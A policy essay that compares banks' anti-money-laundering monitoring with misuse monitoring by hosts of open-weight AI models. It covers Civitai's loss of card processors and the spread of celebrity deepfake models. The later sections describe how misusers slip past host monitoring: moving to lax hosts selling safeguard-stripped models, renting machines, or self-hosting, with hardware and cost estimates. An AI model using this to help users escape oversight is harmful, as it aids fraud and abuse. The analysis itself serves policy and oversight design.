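This system is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress later extended, as FinCEN (2026) recounts in a proposal to overhaul the rules. A 1992 act let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. A 2001 act made such programmes compulsory. The rules now cover eleven kinds of business, including casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals. American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* says the law "deputizes firms"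 to find and report crime.

Banks that monitor transactions poorly face large penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, and in October 2026 Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for illicit-finance failures, as Meizlish reported in *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026).

The law also protects banks that report. If the caterer is honest and somehow learns of the report, he cannot win damages from the bank for filing it. Without this protection, the bank's lawyers would probably advise it to report only customers it was nearly sure about, and the police would lose many of the early, uncertain leads the system exists to provide.

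A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, since a launderer who knew could empty his accounts. Many banks took this to mean they should say as little as possible. In September 2026 five regulators, including FinCEN, issued a joint statement to correct this interpretation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, and may explain that it has closed an account because of suspected fraud. It must not disclose the report or anything that would reveal its existence. This secrecy makes reports less accurate, because customers are best placed to correct mistakes in them but never see them.

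Banks can also share information with each other about customers they suspect, under section 314(b) of the 2001 act. Participation is voluntary, and the number of registered institutions rose from more than 6,100 in fiscal 2024 (FinCEN, 2025) to more than 7,200 a year later. But only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025, so most reports were apparently based on information from a single institution.

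Section 314(a) works in the other direction, from investigators to banks, and looks more productive. Investigators who have credible evidence against someone can send the name through FinCEN to nearly 14,000 financial institutions, which search their records for accounts and transactions. In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per name. One request can find all the accounts of a launderer who spreads his money over nine banks, even though he may look unremarkable to each of them.

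Hosts could use something similar. After the LameHug attack, Ukraine's response team could have sent the malware's two prompts to every inference provider. Any host that had kept its users' prompts, or fingerprints of them, could then have named the accounts that submitted the two.

### Sixteen million alerts

FinCEN publishes how many suspicious activity reports it receives but not how many alerts banks review to produce them. The best public figures on alerts are old. They come from a 2018 survey of 19 banks, each with roughly $50 billion or more in assets, reported in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 reports. They employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on the work. The institute is the banks' lobby group and wanted lighter rules, so it had a reason to emphasise the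 waste, although banks have to know counts like these.

The banks filed one report for every 25 alerts, so up to 96% of alerts led to no report. Vendors of monitoring software and their critics often say, usually without a source, that 90–95% of money-laundering alerts are "false positives". The survey is the nearest thing to primary evidence for that claim, but it doesn't quite support it, for two reasons. First, one report can draw on several alerts. If the average report drew on three, 12% of alerts contributed to one. Second, the 96% measures what the banks' employees decided, and nobody knows how often they were right. They may have closed alerts about real launderers and reported honest customers.

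Banks use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. For safety classifiers, it means the share of legitimate activity that is flagged, and by that measure banks' false alerts are far rarer. If the 19 banks handled 50 billion transactions in 2017 (an invented but plausible figure), 15.4 million false alerts would be about 0.03% of them, which is lower than the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's two-stage system flags. Most of the banks' alerts were still false because crime is so rare.

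Banks also screen customers and wire transfers against government lists of sanctioned people and companies, which finds even fewer true matches. The institute's survey put their median rate at 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks had found no true customer matches.

Dividing the $2.4 billion by the 16 million alerts gives $150 per alert. This overstates the cost of a review, because the money also paid for identifying customers and for 5.2 million routine reports of large cash transactions. Still, it suggests that a host's budget of one minute of a reviewer's time per alert may be too little. At $150 each, the 1,076 alerts from a low-error classifier on a million agent requests would cost about $161,000, sixteen times what the host earned from the requests.

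Banks have grown busier since 2017. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also relies on FinCEN's data, counts 4.105 million reports in calendar 2025, 8% more than the year before. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million of them. The total is well below FinCEN's 4.8 million for the fiscal year. The two periods differ by only three months, so the counts probably include different things. If every bank and credit union still reviewed 25 alerts for each report, they would have reviewed about 55 million alerts in 2025. Better software may have lowered the ratio, but no public survey shows this.

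### What do the police do with the reports?

Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports at the banks in the 2018 survey that tracked this. If that rate had held for all 640,000 reports, about 25,600 would have led to an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts. Critics often cite the 4% figure. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* mentions it along with a complaint from Camden Fine, former head of an association of small banks, that the reports are "like hay straws" with perhaps a needle among them.

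The 4% understates use of the reports, because a bank learns only about inquiries that reach it. A detective who finds what she needs in the database has no reason to call the bank. The number of searches isn't a good measure of use either. Authorised users ran 63.9 million searches of the database in fiscal 2025, but about 96% came from federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, and many of those were presumably automatic name checks.

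Of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had a main subject who appeared in at least one report under the Bank Secrecy Act. This is weak evidence that the reports helped, because they include more than 21 million cash reports a year, and anyone who runs a busy restaurant will be in some of them. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report. About nine in ten of those, or roughly one investigation in ten overall, began with a suspicious activity report. That is a respectable contribution from one source of leads, though the agency's work is unusually financial.

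In fiscal 2025, reports were linked to 47.6% of the FBI's active investigations into organised drug crime, 38.8% of those into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. Across the five programmes that FinCEN lists, a total of about 20,000 suspicious activity reports named a subject of an FBI investigation, or 0.4% of a year's filings. The share that proves useful is higher, because other agencies use other reports and some reports become useful years later, but most are still unlikely ever to matter to an investigation.

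FinCEN prefers to cite a survey of about 1,400 users of its search tool, 91% of whom found the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. It concedes in a footnote that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that investigators will naturally favour having more information, especially when somebody else pays for it, and that each of the 63.9 million searches should have required a warrant. The users' opinion still deserves some weight, because investigators know things about their own cases that do not appear in FinCEN's tables. Lormel (2018), a former FBI official, told a Senate subcommittee that the reports were "essential" to defending the country and its economy.

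The reports seem to be most useful when somebody can read them together. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards in fiscal 2025, investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports of all kinds, or about 437 per case. These cases were chosen as standouts, but they illustrate how a report too vague to justify an inquiry can help complete a pattern. FinCEN also pools reports to study whole types of crime. In September 2026 it linked 33,904 of them to cryptocurrency investment scams run from overseas, with $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. Hosts of open-weight models have no shared collection of this kind, so if thirty of them each had a weak suspicion about the same fraudster, nobody could combine the suspicions.

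### Why banks report so much

A bank may pay a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars if it fails to report a money launderer, but only the cost of the paperwork if it reports an honest customer. Baer, who spoke for a trade association of large banks, said that compliance officers therefore had "powerful incentives" to file reports defensively. He later argued before the Senate, in *Testimony of Greg Baer* (2018), that bank examiners grade a bank on what they can count, such as alerts and reports, and know nothing of the cases it helped to solve.

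Banks have trouble improving because they rarely hear what became of a report. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* explains that reports are evaluated mostly when they are filed, before the police have done anything, and are judged on clear writing and correctly completed boxes, so a bank can score well for reports that nobody used. In 2009, when banks were complaining about the effort of reporting, GAO, the auditing office of Congress, was already examining how much agencies used the reports.

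Raising the reporting thresholds would mostly cut cash reports, which are less interesting than suspicious activity reports. According to a FinCEN analysis that GAO later cited, doubling both thresholds would have reduced banks' cash reports by 65% in 2018, but their suspicious activity reports by only 21%. Law enforcement agencies were generally worried about losing either kind of report.

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal is meant to change the incentives instead. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, the agency accepts that banks cannot detect every illicit payment and that a programme can be effective even if some get through. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, with enforcement aimed at "significant or systemic" failures. This should reduce defensive reporting somewhat if examiners enforce the rules this way. But FinCEN's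 proposal would not change the reports themselves or give banks better information about how the police use them, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out. Banks would be allowed to concentrate on what works, but they would still lack the feedback they need to identify it.

A host of open-weight models has nearly the opposite incentives to a bank. If it misses a fraudster, it will probably never find out, and it still gets paid for the tokens he uses. If it wrongly suspends a software company, it loses a customer that can buy the same model elsewhere the same day. A host left to itself will therefore tend to flag too little, whereas a bank flags too much. A law that merely copied the banks' penalties could lead hosts to flag too much as well.

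### Where the money goes instead

It is much harder to say how much crime bank monitoring prevents, because a launderer deterred by the rules leaves no record. Plenitude Consulting's *US Treasury Releases 2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the Treasury's assessment names much the same main sources of criminal money as before, including fraud, drugs and cybercrime. These crimes might have been more common without monitoring, so their persistence does not show that monitoring has failed.

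There is good evidence that criminals adapt to monitoring. Some split their deposits to avoid the $10,000 rule, which they would have no reason to do if it didn't affect them. In the 2018 survey, banks that recorded alerts by type reported that 18% concerned this practice, known as structuring. Other criminals move money outside banks for part of its route. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN issued warnings about smuggled cash, cryptocurrency machines and Chinese laundering networks that serve Mexican cartels. Such a network can pay a cartel without needing a bank to send money across a border. It can take the cartel's dollars in Los Angeles, sell them to a Chinese customer who wants dollars abroad, collect yuan from him in China, and pay the cartel in Mexico.

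Yet FinCEN knows about these networks partly through reports from financial institutions. Someone eventually wants to use the dollars to pay university fees or buy a house, and financial institutions can then see the money again. A criminal who leaves the banks will therefore often face a check later, whereas someone who moves from a hosted model to a private machine never has to use a host again.

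Governments have also extended monitoring to new ways of moving money, but unevenly. A 2025 US law treats issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, as financial institutions and requires them to run anti-money-laundering programmes. In October 2026, however, FinCEN dropped a proposed rule on mixers, which pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and a 2020 proposal on wallets that people control themselves (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). Such wallets are the closest financial equivalent of a self-hosted model, because no company stands between the user and the transaction.

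None of this measures displacement, the move of crime from a monitored channel to an unmonitored one. To measure it, a researcher would need to compare a place where monitoring changed with a similar place where it did not. A recent change to a FinCEN order may allow this comparison. The order requires money-transfer shops near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. In September 2026, FinCEN narrowed its coverage in Texas and New Mexico from whole counties to particular ZIP codes. If small cash transfers fell in the ZIP codes still covered and rose just outside them, launderers had probably moved their transactions. The researcher would need the shops' own records, because shops outside those ZIP codes no longer have to report the small transactions.

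### Customers that banks turn away

Monitoring also leads banks to turn away customers who have done nothing wrong. Banks sometimes close or refuse accounts for a whole type of customer because checking each one costs too much, a practice known as de-risking. Suppose a small relief charity sends money to Syria every month to buy medicine, and each payment triggers an alert. At $150 per alert, the bank spends $1,800 a year on reviews, probably more than it earns from the account, and it still runs some risk of a fine. Closing the account makes commercial sense even though the payments are legitimate.

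Charities that work in conflict zones still report difficulties with banking. The Charity & Security Network, which represents them, wrote about their access to banks for the international evaluation of the United States in 2026, and the podcast AML Conversations discussed what it wrote. The network found improvements since 2016, including exemptions for humanitarian work, but also continuing problems. The secrecy rules make matters worse because a charity that has lost its account may not be able to find out whether the bank suspected it, misread a transfer or wanted less work. The charity then cannot correct any error before it applies to another bank.

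A host would face the same problem with a two-person security consultancy that spends $40 a month on tokens and triggers fifty alerts. At $5 for a ten-minute review, the host would spend $250 checking a customer who pays it $40. It might well ban penetration testing. The consultancy would suffer less than the charity, because it could run an open-weight model on a rented machine the same evening. But a criminal who had lost his account could do the same, and the host could no longer monitor either of them.

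### Card fraud, where the victim complains

Banks use a different kind of monitoring for payment cards. When a cardholder buys something, software scores the payment's fraud risk in a fraction of a second, using factors such as the amount, the shop, the location and the customer's habits. If the score is high enough, the bank declines the payment or sends a text message asking whether the purchase is genuine. The cardholder can usually answer immediately. If a fraudulent payment gets through, it appears on her statement, and she has a strong incentive to dispute it. US law limits her liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50, so the bank or the shop normally bears the loss and also has an incentive to prevent further fraud.

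The bank learns from these complaints which of the software's decisions were right. If 1,000 of a million card payments are fraudulent, the software might block 700 of them along with 2,100 genuine purchases. Cardholders confirm by text message which blocked payments were genuine, and over the next month other cardholders dispute the 300 frauds that got through. The bank then knows that its recall was 70% and its precision 25%. It can change the threshold, measure both again the next month, and train its models on the corrected labels. These labels are plentiful and arrive quickly, though some are wrong because people overlook small charges or dispute purchases they really made.

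Laundering produces no complaint from a victim, because the drug dealer and the man who moves his money are both satisfied with the transaction, and whoever suffered from the original crime cannot see the payment. The bank can train a model only on its analysts' opinions, so the model may learn to repeat their mistakes. The bank knows that it filed a report on 4% of its alerts, but it does not know how many launderers triggered no alert.

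Complaints also help to recover money. FinCEN runs a programme that contacts foreign authorities when a victim reports a theft committed by email or online. In fiscal 2025 it received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze $182.2 million, about half, and returned $95.5 million to victims. These results are not typical of fraud, because the programme handled only 392 referrals and victims who go to the authorities quickly probably have better prospects than others. Still, a victim can identify the criminal payment while there is time to stop it, whereas a suspicious activity report may arrive weeks after the money has gone.

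### Which kind of monitoring does a host resemble?

For most misuse, a host is in the position of a bank looking for launderers. Suppose a fraudster has a model write a notice that a supplier's bank details have changed. The fraudster got what he paid for and will not complain to the host. The company that receives the notice may pay $80,000 to the wrong account and discover this a month later, but it cannot tell from the email which model wrote it or which host ran the model. The company will call its bank. About half of the money that FinCEN's partners froze came from business email compromise, the category that includes this trick. Somebody therefore does learn which notices were fraudulent, but that information never reaches the host.

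Stolen API keys are the exception because, as with stolen cards, the victim tends to report the theft. A developer who usually pays $30 a month and receives a bill for $12,000 will complain to the host within days. The host can then label every request made with the key during the theft, learn what the thief's traffic looked like, and search for similar traffic in other accounts. It also has a financial reason to do so, since it may have to cancel the bill. A host should therefore be able to build a good detector of stolen keys and measure its accuracy. This would have helped less against LameHug, which probably sent too few requests with each token for the owner to notice the cost.

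Hosts can find their false alarms more easily than banks can. A developer whose account stops working mid-job will object immediately, and the host can ask what the requests were for. A bank can ask similar questions, but it can't tell the customer about a report and invite a correction. Fraudsters can object too, and a fraudster with a language model can write a convincing but false explanation that he was doing security research. The host would have to check the claim against something harder to fake, such as a contract with the company whose systems the customer was testing.

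Finding missed misuse is harder, and a host would have to create its own evidence. It could pay testers to send realistic harmful requests from ordinary accounts, mixed with normal work, and measure what share its monitor catches. Real criminals might be cleverer or more careless than the testers, so the result would be a rough estimate, but most banks lack even that for money laundering. Hosts could also ask the police and security researchers to send back any prompts, keys or model-written text they recover. Congress asked for better feedback to banks in 2020, after fifty years with little of it, and a reporting system for hosts could include feedback from the start.

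Prompts partly make up for these weaknesses, because they often reveal more about a customer's purpose than payments do. Hosts can also refuse a harmful request before answering it, which is much better than reporting it a month later. But hosts usually know far less than banks do about who their customers are. Proposals for bank-style identification of cloud customers are meant to close this gap.

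| | Banks | Hosts of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Data seen | Payer, recipient, amount and date; seldom the purpose | Full text of requests and responses; seldom how the customer uses them |
| Identity of the customer | Checked name, address and date of birth; owners of businesses, less reliably | Often an email address and a payment card; behind a router, perhaps only an identifier |
| Time of action | Before approval for card payments; usually afterwards for laundering | Can refuse before the model answers |
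| Feedback on false alarms | Cardholders reply at once; customers never learn of a laundering report | Suspended customers complain, honest or not |
| Feedback on missed crime | Cardholders dispute charges; very little for laundering | Owners of stolen keys complain; very little for fraud or malware |
| Duty to report and legal protection | Must report suspicion; the law shields them from customers' claims | No comparable US system for misuse in general; separate rules for CSAM |
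| Sharing | Central database, police requests to nearly 14,000 institutions, voluntary exchange between banks | Published reports and informal tips |
| Penalty for missing crime | Fines of up to $1.2 billion in 2026 | Usually none; strict monitoring may cost customers |
| Ease of going elsewhere | Another bank repeats the checks; cash and cryptocurrency are harder to use and often lead back to a bank | Another host sells the identical model, or the user runs it privately |

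## Civitai and the card companies

Payment companies have already pressed Civitai into changing what its users may make, without seeing any of their prompts. Civitai, founded in 2022, distributes open-weight image models and also runs them for people who lack the hardware. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12–13 million visitors a month by November 2024.

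Many of the files on the site are LoRAs, small add-ons that teach a model to draw something it would otherwise draw badly or not at all, such as a particular actress or a sexual position. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as depicting a celebrity. They came from 2,804 users and had almost 15 million downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted identifiable women. A LoRA of an actress can also produce a film poster, so not all of these models were used for pornography, but a user can combine one with another LoRA that adds nudity.

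Users pay for images in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs $1 per thousand. If someone buys $10 of Buzz with a card, the payment company learns only that Civitai made a $10 sale. The buyer may spend the Buzz on pictures of dragons or on fake nudes of a colleague, and only Civitai and its technical suppliers can see which.

### How a card network reaches a host

Visa and Mastercard have no direct contract with most merchants. They set rules for the banks that accept card payments on merchants' behalf, and those banks pass the rules on, often through a processor such as Stripe. If a merchant breaks a rule, the card company can fine the bank, which will try to recover the money from the processor or the merchant. Mastercard's rules forbid illegal transactions and any that the company thinks may damage its brand. Since 2021 Mastercard has also required sites that sell adult content to document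 the age and consent of everyone shown. Image generators have trouble complying because the people in their images are either fictional or real people who probably don't know the images exist.

A processor has little to gain from a doubtful merchant. Suppose a host takes $5 million a year in card payments and the processor keeps 0.5% of that, or $25,000. One fine of $100,000 would cancel four years' earnings from the host. Dropping the host is cheaper than studying its moderation to decide whether the risk is small, much as banks that monitor transactions sometimes drop relief charities. The host can then lose most of its income, because few customers will go to the trouble of paying another way.

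### How Civitai lost its processor

In 2023 OctoML, the first business partner to press Civitai over abuse, received the prompts that Civitai's users typed and generated the images on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML executives had said some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML began filtering images itself and then ended the relationship, and Civitai said it had a possible replacement. Stripe was less strict at the time. It processed Civitai's payments while refusing to serve the adult industry, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*.

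Civitai (2025) says that payment processors hardened their position in January 2025, telling it to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments, and that they would not accept better moderation instead. In April, Civitai tried a partial concession. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped creators from earning money on the likenesses of real people, and made those likenesses harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*).

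The April rules did not keep Civitai's card processor from leaving. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that the processor would stop serving the site that Friday, and the processor left a day early, without warning. Civitai said that some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high risk, especially those that allow sexual content, even if the content is legal and moderated. When users asked why it did not now reverse the April rules, Civitai replied that specialist processors would not open talks without them.

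In the same week, Civitai removed every model and image of a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) describes the removal as a condition, to be met within days, for continuing talks with specialist payment partners. It also cites new laws, including the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had just signed. Civitai might have had to restrict sexual deepfakes anyway, but the urgency and breadth of the ban seem to have come from the payment companies. These announcements do not name Visa or Mastercard. The card networks may have asked for the changes, or the processors may have guessed what the networks would want.

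The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53%. Civitai does not publish its revenue, so its loss of income could be larger or smaller than 53%. Some of the people who stopped buying had probably stocked up, because in May Civitai had urged users to buy Buzz in bulk and pay for a year's membership while their cards still worked. In the meantime, it sold gift cards and accepted cryptocurrency.

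### One model, two shop windows

Card payments returned in October 2025, but only for a separate site, Civitai Green, which excluded sexual content and used Stripe. The main site kept its sexual content and did not accept cards. Civitai also stopped users from generating sexual images with the free Buzz they earn by taking part in the site. It said it did this partly because of the processors' requirements and partly because people had been using free Buzz to test harmful requests against its safety systems.

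Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) credits the company's improved moderation for Stripe's return. Moderation may have helped, but Stripe agreed to serve a site without pornography, which is close to what the processors had demanded in January.

Civitai later swapped the sites' roles. According to *Civitai alternative*, an advertisement from Sogni, a competitor, Civitai moved mature content to a new address, civitai.red, in April 2026 and accepts only cryptocurrency there. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's own notices, confirms that both sites were running in November. Since that month, creators have been able to give the same model a different title, description and cover picture on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content. Both listings share the same files, download counts and reviews.

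The split has therefore separated the sexual material from card payments without removing it. A payment processor that inspects civitai.com will find a model listed without sexual material, though the same model can be advertised for producing it on civitai.red.

### Where the deepfake models went

Civitai did not publish how many models of real people it removed, but the removal was very large if most of the 34,000 celebrity models were still on the site in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described the site as a critical resource for making images of real people.

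Within about two months, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the 34,000 models, or roughly one in seven, to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Uploading a file there is free, so the people who moved the models did not need a card processor. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that users can also keep models on their own machines or share them privately, where Civitai's rules have no effect. Users had downloaded the celebrity models 15 million times before the ban, an average of about 440 times each.

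Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a tool for importing models from Civitai. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (404 Media, 2025) reported that Tensor.Art also restricted pornography and celebrity models in July 2025 and switched off the import tool. The article quotes an announcement in which Tensor.Art blamed the earlier controversy at Civitai and "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations". The card companies could put pressure on both sites, whereas a host can monitor only its own.

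Civitai has not fully enforced its ban on real people's likenesses. Ghosh and colleagues studied "bounties", in which a user offers Buzz to whoever best fulfils a request. Among 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, they confirmed 323 that asked for a real person's likeness, 289 of them for a woman's. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024 and extended the ban to the whole site in May 2025. Some such requests were still on the site when the paper appeared in January 2026, though Ghosh and colleagues do not say whether they were new or had never been taken down.

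There is very little evidence on whether people made fewer deepfakes. One Civitai user, in *Beyond the Peak* (2025), counted 12% fewer published images in the first four days of July 2025 than in the same days of the previous four months. The sample is short and includes images of every kind. It also leaves out images that users kept to themselves, as most people presumably do with a fake nude of someone they know. A better test would be to count new deepfakes of the same few hundred women on forums where people trade deepfakes, before and after May 2025.

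The ban probably made deepfakes harder to produce for people with little skill. They could once search for an actress's LoRA and run it in the browser, but now they have to find a copy elsewhere and a machine to run it on. A determined user can do both, or pay someone to train a replacement. This may not cost much, since the average reward for a sexual request of any kind in Ghosh and colleagues' data was $6.

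### Lawful material

Civitai's ban on depicting real people covered all images, including innocent ones. Civitai gave the example of Indiana Jones fan art, which it removed because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Of the 323 requests that Ghosh and colleagues confirmed, 299 were not overtly sexual. Some of those may still have led to sexual images or upset the person depicted, but a rule limited to sexual deepfakes would have allowed many of them. Nobody has counted how much lawful material Civitai removed.

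Other sites have had similar losses. Fansly, where creators sell adult content to subscribers, banned much of the art made by furries, fans of humanlike animal characters. Fansly said payment processors classed some of this art as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*.

In the best-known case, the video game shop Steam removed many adult titles in July 2025, after the Australian campaign group Collective Shout had lobbied payment companies about games depicting rape and incest. Steam also banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors or their card networks. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search, including ones that no one had complained about, while it reviewed them. It began to relist free ones about a week later.

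Mastercard replied on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or demanded restrictions on game sites. It said that it allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. Valve, which runs Steam, answered that Mastercard had dealt with Valve's processors and their banks instead of with Valve, and that the processors had cited Mastercard's rule on damage to its brand. Both accounts can be true, because if a network fines banks for breaking a vague rule, the processors will remove lawful material to be safe, and the network can honestly say that it never asked them to.

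### What a payment company can do that a host cannot

The developer of an open-weight model cannot make every host monitor its traffic, so a strict host may lose customers to a lax one. Card networks come closest to having that power, because their rules apply to every host that takes cards. If the networks required these hosts to screen for sexual deepfakes, no host could win card-paying customers by refusing.

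Enforcement has been too uneven for that. Stripe served Civitai in 2023 and now serves only the less explicit part of its site. Sogni advertises more than 50 "uncensored" models behind an age filter and says it takes cards. Hosts of text models with their safeguards removed have attracted less attention, but those that rely on cards are open to the same pressure.

Payment companies can also push a host to monitor more closely. Their pressure gave Civitai a commercial reason to do monitoring that most hosts have little reason to pay for. At the start of 2025 Civitai screened prompts with OpenAI's moderation service and a list of patterns covering 18,000 concepts. In March it added a model that examines the generated images. In April the processors wanted several new categories of content covered, and Civitai says it did this within hours, when its old system would have needed weeks. By November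 it was also detecting celebrities' faces and, with the child-safety organisation Thorn, CSAM.

A payment company cannot identify which users are responsible for misuse. When Civitai's processor left, all of the site's users lost card payments on the same day, whether or not they had made fake nudes. Civitai could have used prompts to identify those who had. It could also have checked its most frequent requesters first, since the top 20% of users who posted deepfake bounties posted 56% of them. But the top 20% of users who posted non-sexual bounties posted 53% of those, so frequent posting alone would have been a poor sign of abuse.

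Card companies also react mainly to what embarrasses them. Civitai's models and many of its images were on public pages, where journalists and campaigners could see them. A company that hosts text models has no public gallery, so if a customer uses a model to write ransomware or a false notice about a supplier's bank details, no outsider sees the request and no card network receives a complaint. The LameHug attackers probably used stolen tokens or free credit, so there may have been no card payment to refuse.

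If civitai.red does accept only cryptocurrency, the card companies have already imposed their heaviest penalty, refusing to process its payments, and have little left to threaten it with. Civitai, however, still receives the prompts that people type there and can close their accounts.

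## Moving to self-hosted models

Someone banned by Civitai or any other host can keep using the same open-weight models because the files are public. They can find a less careful host, rent a machine, use their own hardware, or send prompts to a server that a stranger has left unprotected. Renting or owning the machine counts as self-hosting because no host handles the prompts. The four options differ in cost, the skill required, and how much other people can still see.

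### A laxer host or a rented machine

Changing hosts can take only a few minutes. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer often only has to replace a web address, a key and the name of the model. Abliteration.ai, which sells access to stripped models, advertises this compatibility on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. The page also advertises a stripped version of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models. The new host receives the same kinds of information as the old one and could monitor for misuse just as well, but it may not want to. The old host sees only that the account has stopped sending requests, which also happens when an honest customer finishes a project.

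Customers who rent a machine install the model themselves and send their prompts straight to it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what the company that owns the machine could still find out. The company has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. The paper argues that the company could probably use these to infer the type of work, such as training a model or running one, and the amount of computation, without reading any content. Training tends to keep many processors close to full load for days or weeks, while the load from answering prompts usually rises and falls with demand. To learn more, such as what data a customer trained on, the company would need access to the customer's code and data.

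Heim and colleagues had in mind customers who spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. Ordinary misuse is tiny by comparison. Suppose the studio behind the fake dating profiles had run a model with 27 billion parameters on rented machines. It sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If each message required the model to process 2,200 tokens, and each token took two operations per parameter (a common rule of thumb), the total would be:

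2.36 million × 2,200 × 2 × 27 billion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that this threshold does not apply to inference. The studio's two weeks of fraud would have needed about 1/36,000 as many operations, which a few consumer graphics cards could supply. Even if the owner of the machines had measured the work exactly, it would have learned only that a small customer was running a model.

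The machine's owner would still know something about the customer from the account, the payment and the network addresses that connect to the machine. If investigators traced an attack there, the owner could name the account holder and switch the machine off. A host behind a router is in nearly the reverse position, because it sees the prompts but knows little about the customer. A rental company that takes cryptocurrency and doesn't ask who its customers are would know neither the customer nor the prompts.

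### How much hardware does a model need?

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in the processors' memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Many data-centre processors have 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters takes 18 of them.

The real files are larger, partly because the format stores an extra number for each block of parameters. Hyperstack, which rents out processors, measured the download at 1.56 terabytes. That raises the number of processors needed to 20, not counting working memory for conversations. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be ready. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, says that one machine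 with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 processors can run the model, though many teams could not afford to buy one.

A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory at the same precision. It fits on a single 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card, with about 10 gigabytes left for working memory.

Rental prices vary between sellers and change often. The table assumes $3 an hour for an 80-gigabyte processor and $0.40 for a consumer card.

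| Model | Size at four bits per parameter | Hardware for the parameters alone | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.4 TB (1.56 TB as downloaded) | 20 processors of 80 GB | $1,440 |
| The Qwen model that LameHug used, 32 billion | 16 GB | One consumer card of 24 GB | About $10 |
| A 27-billion-parameter model | 13.5 GB | One consumer card of 24 GB | About $10 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | A good laptop | None |

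An agent's request on OpenRouter costs a cent on average, so the $1,440 for a day's rent would buy 144,000 requests from a host. K3 may well cost more than the average model, but someone with a few hundred prompts would still pay far more to run it privately. But he would not need to rent the processors for a whole day. Downloading K3 over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 21 minutes, and four hours' rent would cost $240. That would not deter a fraudster who hopes to divert a payment of $80,000. He might find it harder to get 20 processors working together, though a coding agent could help him with that too.

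How much he would lose by settling for the smaller model is less certain, because government testers have concentrated on the largest open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the open-weight model best at hacking. In a joint test by British and American evaluators, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A model a hundredth of K3's size would presumably do worse.

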